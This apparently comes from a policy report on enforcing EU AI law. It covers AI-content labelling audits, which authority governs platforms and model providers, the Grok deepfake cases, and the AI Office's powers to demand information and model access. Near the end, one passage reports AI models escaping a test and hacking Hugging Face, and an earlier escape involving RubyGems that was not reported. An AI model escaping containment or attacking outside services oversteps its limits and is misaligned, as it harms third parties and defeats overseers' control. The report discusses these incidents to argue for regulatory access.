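On 10 June 2026, the Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, drafted by independent experts. Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance with Article 50 (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). According to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*, the Commission and the member states' AI Board have endorsed it as an adequate way to comply. The code is for providers and deployers, so it does not commit a platform to label what its users post.

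### European law, Chinese law and platform policies

The DSA lists prominent labels on deceptive synthetic content among the measures that very large platforms may adopt to reduce systemic risks. China's labelling measures go further by requiring platforms to label AI-generated content. If a platform finds the required mark in an upload's metadata (the descriptive information stored inside a file), it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares AI use, it must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If it finds only other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

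The company rows below are based on the policies that *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) recorded on 8 August 2026. TikTok has a Chinese parent company, ByteDance, but is included because most of the audits cover it.

| Rules | Maker of the AI tool | Person or firm posting | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Must mark output and provide detection | Must label deepfakes, if acting professionally | No duty as host; encouraged to keep marks |
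| DSA | No labelling duty | No labelling duty | Very large platforms must reduce risks; labels are one option |
| China's labelling measures | Must add hidden marks, and visible labels where content could mislead | Must declare AI content | Must check for marks and label |
| Instagram | Not covered | Must label photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not images | Labels output from Meta's tools and files with standard marks; some labels only in the description |
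| YouTube | Not covered | Must disclose photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | Uses its own tools' signals, C2PA records and an internal detector; some labels only in the description |
| X | Not covered | May label; certain deceptive media banned | Labels automatically by an undisclosed method; labels visible on the post |
| TikTok | Not covered | Must label realistic AI scenes or people | Uses its own tools' signals and C2PA records; labels visible on the post |

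Instagram's exemption for images looks odd because the AI Act makes no such distinction. According to Meta's help page, quoted by Gao and colleagues, images will still get a label "if Meta's systems detect they were AI-generated". Instagram's labelling of images therefore depends mainly on the mark surviving.

### How a label should reach the viewer, and where it gets lost

When an AI tool generates an image or video, it can attach a record to the file, usually in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. The record, also known as Content Credentials, names the tool and lists what it did. A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the record since. The record contains a hash, a short code calculated from the image or video. Changing a single bit of the image or video produces a different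 hash, which no longer matches the one in the record.

The tool can also add an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels. A watermark holds less information but survives more processing, and it can point to a fuller record stored elsewhere. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) therefore recommends using both. Neither proves that a picture is true or false. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, warns that a watermark can mislead if someone copies it onto another image.

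Some tools add no machine-readable mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues found only a visible logo on an image and a video from Luma. Other tools add a mark in only some versions of a product. In October 2025, the developer version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials.

A screenshot makes a new file without the original's credentials. An ordinary download can also remove them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that right-clicking on a Sora video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy with no credentials. People can therefore remove credentials without meaning to hide anything.

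**Upload.** Many platforms discard metadata when they compress and convert uploaded files. A platform can still label the post if it reads the metadata first, but a copy downloaded from it and posted elsewhere will lack that metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files where the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original marks were gone. The marks that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors look for survived. TikTok consistently wrote a new AI mark into the files.

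A platform can detect a mark only if it looks for the kind that the AI tool used. In March 2026, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Meta's AI tool used a plain metadata tag, while Google's and OpenAI's used different versions of C2PA. Instagram seemed to read the plain tag but not C2PA, LinkedIn read C2PA but not the tag, and Pinterest read the tag and OpenAI's version of C2PA but not Google's. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains the tag and recommends that AI tools add both the tag and C2PA.

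A platform may detect the mark without telling the viewer. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps run the C2PA effort, told Indicator, a publication on digital deception, that platforms sometimes use the data only internally. Others put the label where few people look. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected AI-labelled posts and found that the label was directly visible on all posts from TikTok and X, 82% from YouTube and 60% from Instagram. Viewers had to click once or twice to see the label on the rest.

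### What the audits found

| Date | Auditor | Test | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The Washington Post | One Sora video on eight platforms | 1 of 8, in the description only |
| October 2025 | Indicator | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 (33%) |
| March 2026 | Indicator | More than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |
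| September 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues | 17 files from ten tools, in 59 uploads | 36 (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 |

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) is the simplest of these tests. The reporters confirmed that the video carried Content Credentials, posted it with default settings and looked for a warning. Only YouTube showed one, labelling the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. All eight platforms removed the credentials.

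Rijsbosch and colleagues asked each tool for a photorealistic person walking down a street and checked the files with four detection methods. Then they posted the files from an empty account, waited 24 hours and recorded any automatic label. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark. Leaving out Luma's two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%), so they missed about a third of the uploads whose marks free tools could read.

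Platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads with a verifiable C2PA record. Files from the video generators Kling and HappyHorse instead carried the "AIGC" metadata field that China's labelling standard prescribes, and platforms labelled only four of those 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that a company can mark its files as one country requires and still get no label on a platform built around another standard.

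The samples also limit what can be concluded from the platform rates. YouTube received only eight files, so one more label would have raised its score by 12 points. Instagram's rate rose from 14% in March to 82% in September, but the two tests used different tools and files. Still, Instagram labelled all 11 files that carried C2PA records in September, so it has probably begun to read the format that it ignored in the spring.

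Upload tests probably overstate how often platforms label AI content, because the auditors leave intact the marks that AI tools add. Tests of content already in circulation include posts whose makers removed the marks or used tools that never added them. AI Forensics took this approach in June 2025 and found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's search results. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but it was based on only 13 posts.

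Rijsbosch and colleagues did the same on a larger scale in August 2026. They collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts found with keywords such as "war", "migrants" and "trump", and the platforms had labelled only 14 of them (33%). Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The true rate is uncertain because the coders' agreement on what counted as a deepfake was moderate to good (kappa = 0.68) and they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

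A regulator repeating the upload test should add real photographs and copies of the AI-generated files without their machine-readable marks. The photographs would show how often the platform labels genuine content as AI. Without them, a platform that labelled everything would score 100%. The unmarked copies would show whether the platform reads the marks or recognises AI content in some other way. YouTube, for example, labelled Luma's video although it had no machine-readable mark. The regulator should also use several devices, since Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that the device used for the upload affected the result.

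### How the losses multiply

A viewer sees a label only if every step works, so the chance of seeing one is the product of the steps' success rates, each measured among the files that passed the previous step.

Take Instagram. In the September test, 15 of 17 files carried a machine-readable mark (0.88), and Instagram labelled 13 of those 15 (0.87). Among the labelled posts collected separately, 60% showed the label directly (0.60). No audit measured how many ordinary users' files keep their marks until upload, so assume 80%:

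0.88 × 0.80 × 0.87 × 0.60 ≈ 0.37

Only about 37% of the files would reach viewers with a label visible without clicking, although no single step loses more than 40%. This rough estimate leaves out labels that users add themselves and those that a platform applies without finding a mark.

The same calculation can help a regulator decide which changes to prioritise. If every AI tool marked every file, the result would rise only from 37% to 42%. If Instagram showed every label directly on the post, it would rise to 61%. On these figures, full compliance with the provider's marking duty would raise the result much less than a change to the platform's design, which Article 50 does not require.

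### The platforms' explanations

The companies mostly describe their labelling as unfinished. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's findings in October 2025 and told it that labelling would improve. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that adoption of Content Credentials "will take time". Later audits partly support this account. In March 2026, Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved, and by September Instagram had improved too. According to a UK parliamentary briefing that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, X had no specific AI-labelling measures in January 2026. By September it was labelling some uploads automatically.

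Time does not explain all the failures. TikTok's policy lists C2PA records among its detection methods, but the platform missed four of the 11 files that carried them in September, including both of OpenAI's. X recognised both OpenAI files, so their marks were readable. The platforms labelled all six uploads from their own companies' generators but only 30 of the other 53. Recognising a competitor's marks takes coordination, but the companies had already agreed on a common standard for it. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, argues that the platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it". He has an interest in the adoption of IPTC's standard, but the results mostly support him for files with intact marks.

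The platforms have a better case when files carry no marks. They would have to judge from the picture itself, and could mistakenly label a news photographer's real image as fake. YouTube, which introduced an internal detector in May 2026, lets creators remove labels that the detector applied, but not those based on more reliable signals. Creators can use this option to correct mistakes or to dishonestly remove correct labels.

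Platforms also have a legitimate reason to delete metadata at upload, since it can reveal where someone took a photograph. But they can delete the location and still keep the AI mark or replace it with their own, as TikTok does in downloaded files.

### Finding the party responsible

Suppose a student makes a realistic video of a flood in Valencia with an AI tool that marks its output, and posts it as a joke. The platform strips the mark and shows the video without a label. Thousands of people may believe the video, but nobody has broken Article 50, because the provider has met its marking duty, the student is exempt, and the platform is not a deployer.

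The regulator's remaining option is the DSA, under which one missing label is weak evidence of a breach. The DSA requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against systemic risks, and a platform can argue that it reduces the risk by removing deepfakes or showing them to fewer people. Rijsbosch and colleagues did not examine removals and do not claim to have found breaches. Repeated tests in which a large platform ignores a standard mark that its competitors can read would be better evidence, especially if the platform relies on labelling in its own risk report.

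An advertising agency that posted the same video would have had to label it. The Commission's guidelines allow deployers to use a platform's labelling tool if the resulting disclosure is clear. An agency that relies on automatic detection risks failing to comply, because the platform may add no label or put it only in the description, where viewers must click to find it.

Officials therefore need to check the file for a mark before they upload it. If it has none, they need to ask the provider why. The provider also has to explain the lack of a working detector. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of those detectors. If the file had a mark but the platform showed no label, the provider's compliance file will not explain why, so the official has to ask the platform how it handles marks after upload.

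## Establishing which law applies and which authority may act

Before an official can demand an answer from a US company, she has to establish whether the law applies to companies outside the EU, which law covers what the company did, and which authority leads the case. Choosing the wrong authority can waste years, because a court can annul a penalty that the authority had no power to impose.

### Whether the law reaches the company

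The AI Act applies to any company that places AI on the EU market, even for free, if it does so as part of a commercial activity. Article 2(1), which Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) reproduces, also covers companies outside the EU where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If a firm in Texas uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Lyon, the Act covers the firm even if it has never sold software in Europe. However, one of the Act's recitals refers to output that the company intended for use in the EU, so a firm that did not intend its rankings to be used there could argue that the Act does not cover it.

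The GDPR has two tests for whether it applies to a company. If the company has an establishment in the EU, such as a subsidiary or a sales office, the law covers the personal data it handles in the context of that establishment's activities, even on servers in Virginia. The EU's Court of Justice read this test broadly in the 2014 *Google Spain* case, in which the Spanish office only sold advertising. A company with no establishment in the EU is still covered if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, a US company that built a face-search engine from photographs on the web. Clearview disputes that the GDPR applies to it, and it has no EU office from which the authorities could collect the fines.

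The DSA covers services that are offered to users in the EU and have a "substantial connection" with the EU, such as a large number of users relative to the population. The biggest American companies easily meet this test, so they tend to dispute which authority may act rather than whether the law applies.

### Which law covers the conduct

Several laws usually apply to the same event because each regulates different acts. For an AI-made intimate picture, an official can distinguish between training the model on people's photographs, offering a tool that undresses them, asking the tool for the picture, and spreading it on a platform. The GDPR covers companies' use of personal data at every stage. The AI Act covers offering the tool, the DSA covers how the platform handles the picture's spread, and national criminal law covers the person who made or shared it.

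These laws apply side by side. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and the recitals to the AI Omnibus add that the Act's bans do not prevent prosecution. A company facing two authorities can object that it is being punished twice. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice allowed parallel penalties under laws with different aims, provided that the rules are clear, the authorities coordinate and the total penalty is proportionate. An official who opens a second case should therefore record contacts with the first authority from the start.

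She also has to check the dates, because users made most of the Grok pictures before the AI Office could enforce anything and long before the ban on such tools applied.

### The lead authority under the GDPR

The location of a company's main establishment, normally its central administration in the EU, determines its lead authority. In February 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, added that this office must itself decide why and how the company uses personal data. If those decisions are made in San Francisco, registering a subsidiary in Dublin does not give the company a lead authority, and every national authority may act on its own territory.

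The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the Board votes, and the lead authority must adopt a final decision that follows the vote. This appeals to companies because they deal with one regulator and get one answer instead of 27.

An authority that cannot wait for the lead authority to act may impose an urgent measure in its own territory for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, did this in July 2023. It banned Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertisements without a valid legal ground, although Ireland was the lead authority. In October the European Data Protection Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

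### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when ChatGPT became popular, so it had no lead authority. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data at once. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal ground for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users within a day or so.

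On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to change. The company published a fuller privacy notice, let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The service returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block. The changes were modest, but no other European authority had obtained them. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. They also found that more Italians used tools to bypass blocks.

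The rest of the case moved much more slowly. The Garante notified OpenAI of suspected breaches in January 2024. In February, OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users, which made the Irish regulator the lead authority. The Garante kept jurisdiction over earlier conduct. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, ordered a six-month public information campaign, and sent the file to the Irish regulator to examine any continuing breaches. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

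Italy obtained changes in a month through an emergency order, while a fine that took almost 21 months to prepare achieved nothing. To repeat the order today, the Garante would have to show urgency under the GDPR, and its measure would lapse after three months unless the Board or Ireland took it up. It could still act quickly against a company with no EU base. In January 2025 it ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data two days after announcing that it had sent the company questions.

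### Whether Ireland is to blame for slow cases

Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X all have their main EU establishments in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads most of the relevant cases. The table shows how long four of its large cases took, from the complaint or the opening of the inquiry to the announcement of the decision.

| Case | Started | Announced | Years | Fine |
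|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: information given to users | December 2018 | September 2021 | 2.7 | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram: legal ground for personalised advertising | May 2018 | January 2023 | 4.6 | €390 million |
| TikTok: transfers of data to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | 3.6 | €530 million |
| LinkedIn: legal ground for personalised advertising | August 2018 | October 2024 | 6.2 | €310 million |

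Critics say that Ireland is lenient with companies that employ many people there and pay much of its corporation tax. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2023 that the Board had overruled three-quarters of Ireland's decisions in major EU cases, and that Ireland closed 83% of cross-border complaints by amicable settlement. For WhatsApp, the DPC proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million before the Board intervened. In the case about Meta's transfers of data to the United States, it proposed no fine, but the Board's vote led to one of €1.2 billion. In 2025 the Irish government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of the three data protection commissioners, which renewed the criticism.

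The DPC's defenders can point out that it has imposed more than €4 billion in fines, far more than any other European authority. It gets the hardest cases because the companies chose to base themselves in Ireland. Disputes with other authorities also take time, and about eight months of the WhatsApp case came after the DPC had circulated its draft. Leniency is not unique to Ireland either. The campaign group noyb found that only 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The DPC's workload is also growing, partly because people now use AI to write their complaints, as *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports.

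The DPC is often quicker when it asks for a change without a formal decision. In August 2024 it took X to the Irish High Court over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and within days X agreed to suspend the practice. In November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, X stopped training models on information about third parties that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) describes similar contacts with several global technology companies in the preceding weeks. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) cites the regulator's view that this work has significantly improved compliance, though this is the DPC's assessment of itself. Informal promises also leave other companies without a ruling to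 follow.

The overruled drafts are good evidence that Ireland was too lenient, at least until 2023, but weaker evidence that it causes the delay. A regulation adopted in 2025 should help to separate the two questions, because from April 2027 it will generally give any lead authority 12 to 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to a year more for complex cases.

### The split under the Digital Services Act

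The DSA also assigns supervision by country of establishment. Each member state has a digital services coordinator, which normally supervises the companies that have their main establishment there. For very large platforms, however, only the European Commission may enforce the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Either the Commission or the home coordinator may enforce these platforms' other duties, such as handling users' complaints, but the coordinator loses its power over a suspected breach once the Commission opens proceedings on it.

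X's European company is in Dublin, so its home coordinator is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. In November 2025 the regulator opened a DSA case on how X handles users' complaints. It also enforces an Irish online safety code based on the EU's rules for video services. The Irish Times' *X faces Irish investigation over concerns children not protected from pornography* (2026) reports a separate investigation under that code into X's age checks and parental controls. The Commission therefore has wide but incomplete power over X, even for content.

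### The AI Office's exclusive competence

Under the AI Omnibus, only the AI Office may enforce the AI Act against providers of two kinds of system. The first kind is built on the provider's own general-purpose model, as ChatGPT is. The second kind is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems.

The Omnibus makes exceptions for some systems built on a company's own model, which national authorities continue to supervise. These are systems related to products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The Omnibus makes no such exceptions for systems inside very large platforms.

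It also treats companies in the same group as a single company. xAI could not avoid supervision by the AI Office by putting the Grok model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. A start-up in Paris that builds its own product on OpenAI's model stays under French supervision because it and OpenAI belong to different groups.

The AI Office has power over providers, but it has power over a business that uses a provider's system only if both belong to the same corporate group. Suppose a call centre in Seville uses an American company's assistant to infer its employees' emotions from their voices, which Article 5 bans. If the American company also built the underlying model, the AI Office handles that company and a Spanish authority handles the call centre. Neither authority can decide the whole case, and the two need to agree on the facts.

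A national authority that suspects a provider that the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request, naming the company, the facts and the rules at issue. The AI Office must reply within four months, but only to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. For systems inside very large platforms, the recitals make the platform's DSA risk assessment the "first point of entry", though the AI Office may still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards.

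### Grok on X: one affair, many authorities

In January 2026 the Commission could not act against Grok under the AI Act. According to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, it relied instead on Grok's close connection to X, which the DSA already covered. The case it opened on 26 January concerns how X prepared for the risk, so the Commission does not have to prove that any particular picture was illegal.

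Vergnolle notes that one of X's risk reports called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" and still classed its spread as a low risk, which may help the Commission. X's best defence is probably that a chatbot offered elsewhere is not part of its platform. Grok comes in three variants, and this argument is weak for the one that replied to posts on X itself.

X had by then changed the product. On 9 January it limited Grok's public image tool to paying subscribers, which the British government called insulting to victims, and on 14 January it announced the wider restrictions. heise reports that the Commission saw no need for immediate measures, apparently because X kept adjusting its filters. The DSA allows such measures where there is a risk of serious harm. According to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026), the Commission could still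 use them if X made no significant changes, or could accept commitments from the company. When Reuters reporters tested the filters in the second half of January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 prompts, even though they had told it that the people pictured had not consented. X's changes had reduced the number of such images appearing in public, but Grok could still make them, and the Commission's decision to wait looks mistaken in hindsight.

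Data protection authorities examined a different part of the affair, the use of ordinary photographs people had posted online. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes this use. On 17 February the Irish DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had a lawful ground for this processing, had built data protection into the design and had assessed the impact beforehand. The DPC had been investigating Grok's training since April 2025.

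Criminal law can reach individuals and examine their intentions, neither of which the DSA case requires. In January, Paris prosecutors expanded their existing investigation of X to include the deepfakes, and on 3 February they searched its French offices. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

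The quickest binding order in the EU came from a civil court. In March, the Amsterdam District Court ordered X and xAI to stop Grok from digitally undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day they did not comply. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation against online abuse, had requested the order. A judge in urgent civil proceedings can act on a plausible case without the full file a regulator needs, but the order covers only the Netherlands.

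| Question | Authority and law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? | European Commission, DSA | Open since 26 January, undecided |
| Did X use people's photographs lawfully? | Irish DPC, GDPR | Inquiry opened 17 February |
| Does Grok now have adequate safeguards against intimate images? | AI Office, AI Act | AI Office able to act since 2 December |
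| Did X protect people in Britain from illegal images? | Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Opened 12 January; Ofcom gave an update in October |
| Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully in Britain? | Information Commissioner's Office, UK data protection law | Opened 3 February |
| Did the company or its managers commit a crime? | Paris prosecutors, French criminal law | Offices searched in February; prosecutors summoned Musk for April |
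| Must Grok stop undressing people in the Netherlands? | Amsterdam District Court, Dutch civil law | Ordered to stop in March |

A single national regulator does not guarantee speed either. In Britain, Ofcom acted first but was still reporting on the investigation nine months later. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's online safety director, Griffiths (2026), explains part of the reason. Ofcom needs nearly as much evidence for an interim court order disrupting a service as for a final one. Griffiths suggests giving Ofcom a new power to require a company to act at once in urgent cases, without going to court first.

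### The ban on sexual deepfake tools

The AI Act's ban on these tools, which took effect on 2 December 2026, gives European authorities a more direct rule because it concerns what a system can produce and how well its provider has safeguarded it. If the provider did not intend the system to produce the banned images, the ban applies only if the system can do so "without requiring significant technical modification". A regulator can therefore test the system instead of having to argue from a platform's risk report.

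The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and giving people a way to report abuse. A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or learns of. The adequacy of safeguards depends on the state of the art, so one company's filters can be used as evidence against a competitor that has none. Providers of open-source models have a partial defence, because the recitals tie the corrective measures expected of a provider to how it released the system, and a provider cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

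The transitional rules for older high-risk systems do not affect the bans in Article 5, so a system already on the market is not exempt. But the ban does not apply to the pictures Grok made before December. If the AI Office opens a case, it will have to show what Grok can do now.

The ban also does not cover most of the people who ask for the pictures, because the AI Act exempts personal use from both the ban and the duty to label deepfakes. A man who uses AI at home to make a nude image of a colleague from her photograph has not broken the Act. His conduct is a matter for national criminal law, and an EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise at least making such deepfakes and then making them public.

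Supervision of the tools is also split. The AI Office handles Grok, while a small website that runs someone else's open-source model falls to a national authority, which may find that the owner is anonymous and far from Europe. On the day the ban took effect, Benton (2026) reported in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission had demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep these apps off their platforms. Starting with these distributors is sensible because the Commission already supervises all three, but people can reach websites directly without an app store.

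### What central supervision solves and what it leaves divided

When one EU authority supervises the largest companies, they can no longer choose their regulator. OpenAI came under an Irish lead regulator by reorganising its European business. It cannot change its supervisor under the AI Act this way, because the AI Office's power does not depend on where in the EU a company has its office. With enough staff, one authority can also build technical knowledge that 27 would struggle to fund. The Commission can now examine Grok's design together with X's conduct as a platform.

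Central supervision has not yet proved faster. The Commission opened its first DSA case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. Its case against Meta over scam advertisements took about as long to reach preliminary findings as Ireland's WhatsApp case took from start to finish. Much of the delay probably comes from gathering evidence, hearing the company and preparing for an appeal, which any authority has to do.

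National authorities can no longer act alone under the AI Act against the providers that the AI Office supervises. In 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could stop ChatGPT while the rest of Europe was still discussing it. Under the amended AI Act, an Italian authority with the same concern can request an investigation and may wait up to four months to learn whether one will be opened. The Omnibus contains no equivalent of the GDPR's three-month urgent measure for these providers. Authorities can still use the GDPR, but only for problems with personal data.

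Little has changed for the person in the picture. Suppose a man used Grok to digitally undress a woman from Cologne in a photograph. Her regional data protection authority would pass her complaint to the Irish authority in Dublin. A complaint about X's risk measures would go to the European Commission, and one about Grok's safeguards to the AI Office. If she wanted the man punished, she would have to go to the German police.

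## Obtaining information from a company and access to its models

Once an authority has established that it has jurisdiction over a case, it needs evidence, and the company that built an AI model holds most of the evidence about it. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand that information and access to the model. It sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Access to models has been harder to obtain. The EU needed five months to get one of its agencies access to Anthropic's Mythos, which it did through negotiation.

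### Why published documents are not enough

Reading a model's code reveals little about what the model will do. The developer finds out by testing, often on early versions that are never released, and decides which results to publish. It also keeps the logs that show how customers use the model and what happened when a test went wrong. An official with an ordinary account can test the released product, but if it refuses to help with a cyberattack, she cannot tell whether the model has learned to refuse or a separate filter, which someone might bypass, has blocked her request.

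Companies vary in how much they disclose about their models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report issued with the model, Anthropic warned that keeping catastrophic risks low "could be a major challenge", according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Anthropic also disclosed that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. A European official could learn from this that the model was dangerous, but not which of her country's systems it could break into. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, however, reports that many providers had published only a sketchy version of the required training-data summary, or none.

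Incidents are the hardest thing for outsiders to learn about. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI notified the EU. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the company filed no report on an escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. The Commission has acknowledged that the AI Act required a report. Because the AI Office cannot request information about an incident it doesn't know about, it has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a provider's model.

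Companies have a good reason not to publish everything they know, since a detailed account of how a safeguard failed can help attackers. This justifies keeping the details from the public, but not from a regulator that is legally required to keep them confidential.

### The AI Office's powers, in order

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can ask any provider of a general-purpose model for the technical documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company if it ignores that one too.

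The Commission has used a similar sequence under the DSA. In March 2024 it asked Microsoft about the risks of generative AI in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. According to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024), it followed up two months later with a legally binding request and gave Microsoft ten days to answer.

Officials have to word a binding request carefully because the company can challenge it in court. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice annulled requests that the Commission had sent to cement makers in a competition case, because the Commission had explained too vaguely what it suspected. Under EU case law, a company also doesn't have to admit an infringement, although it must still hand over facts and existing documents that may prove one. Officials should therefore ask for the network logs of a named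 test between two dates, the first internal message describing the escape, and the names of the managers who received it, rather than ask the company to explain why its containment was inadequate.

**Interviews.** *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Articles 91 and 92 do not mention interviews, and the article on fines sets no separate penalty for declining one. Under the DSA, the Commission can interview only people who consent. Interviews are probably most useful for finding out which documents to request next.

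Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can do this only if the information it has obtained is not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. The second ground applies especially after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the office. The office must therefore request information before it tests a model for compliance, but it can skip that step when it suspects a systemic risk.

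To evaluate a model, the office can demand access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send the model prompts and receive its answers. It can also demand access through other technical means, including source code. Testing through an API shows how the model behaves, but the company's filters may hide some of the model's abilities unless the company switches the filters off. Source code can show how the filters and monitoring work, but it reveals little about the model's behaviour, which depends on billions of numerical weights set during training.

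An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August covers the means of access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The office has also been consulting outsiders on its methods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations, and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about how qualified and independent outside testers must be.

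Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing information, misleading the Commission, denying access to a model and breaching the underlying duties. CMS also gives 3% for denying access, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or denying access. Those lower figures come from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities.

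Under the DSA, the maximum fine is 1% of turnover for withholding information and 6% for a substantive breach, so a company might pay less by withholding information than by revealing a breach. Under the AI Act, model providers can be fined as much for withholding information as for the breach itself.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He writes that it now expects providers to have their documents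 ready.

Most of the recipients had to answer questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety:

- How do they protect the model, physically and digitally, so that neither people nor an AI can steal it?
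- How much access do outside evaluators get, and what does the company do with their recommendations?
- How does the company monitor the use of a model after release?

Virkkunen said that the safety questions had not gone to every provider because the Commission already had a close dialogue with some of them. Informal dialogue saves work on both sides, but a company that gives a vague answer in an informal meeting risks no fine, while the same answer to a formal request could be an offence.

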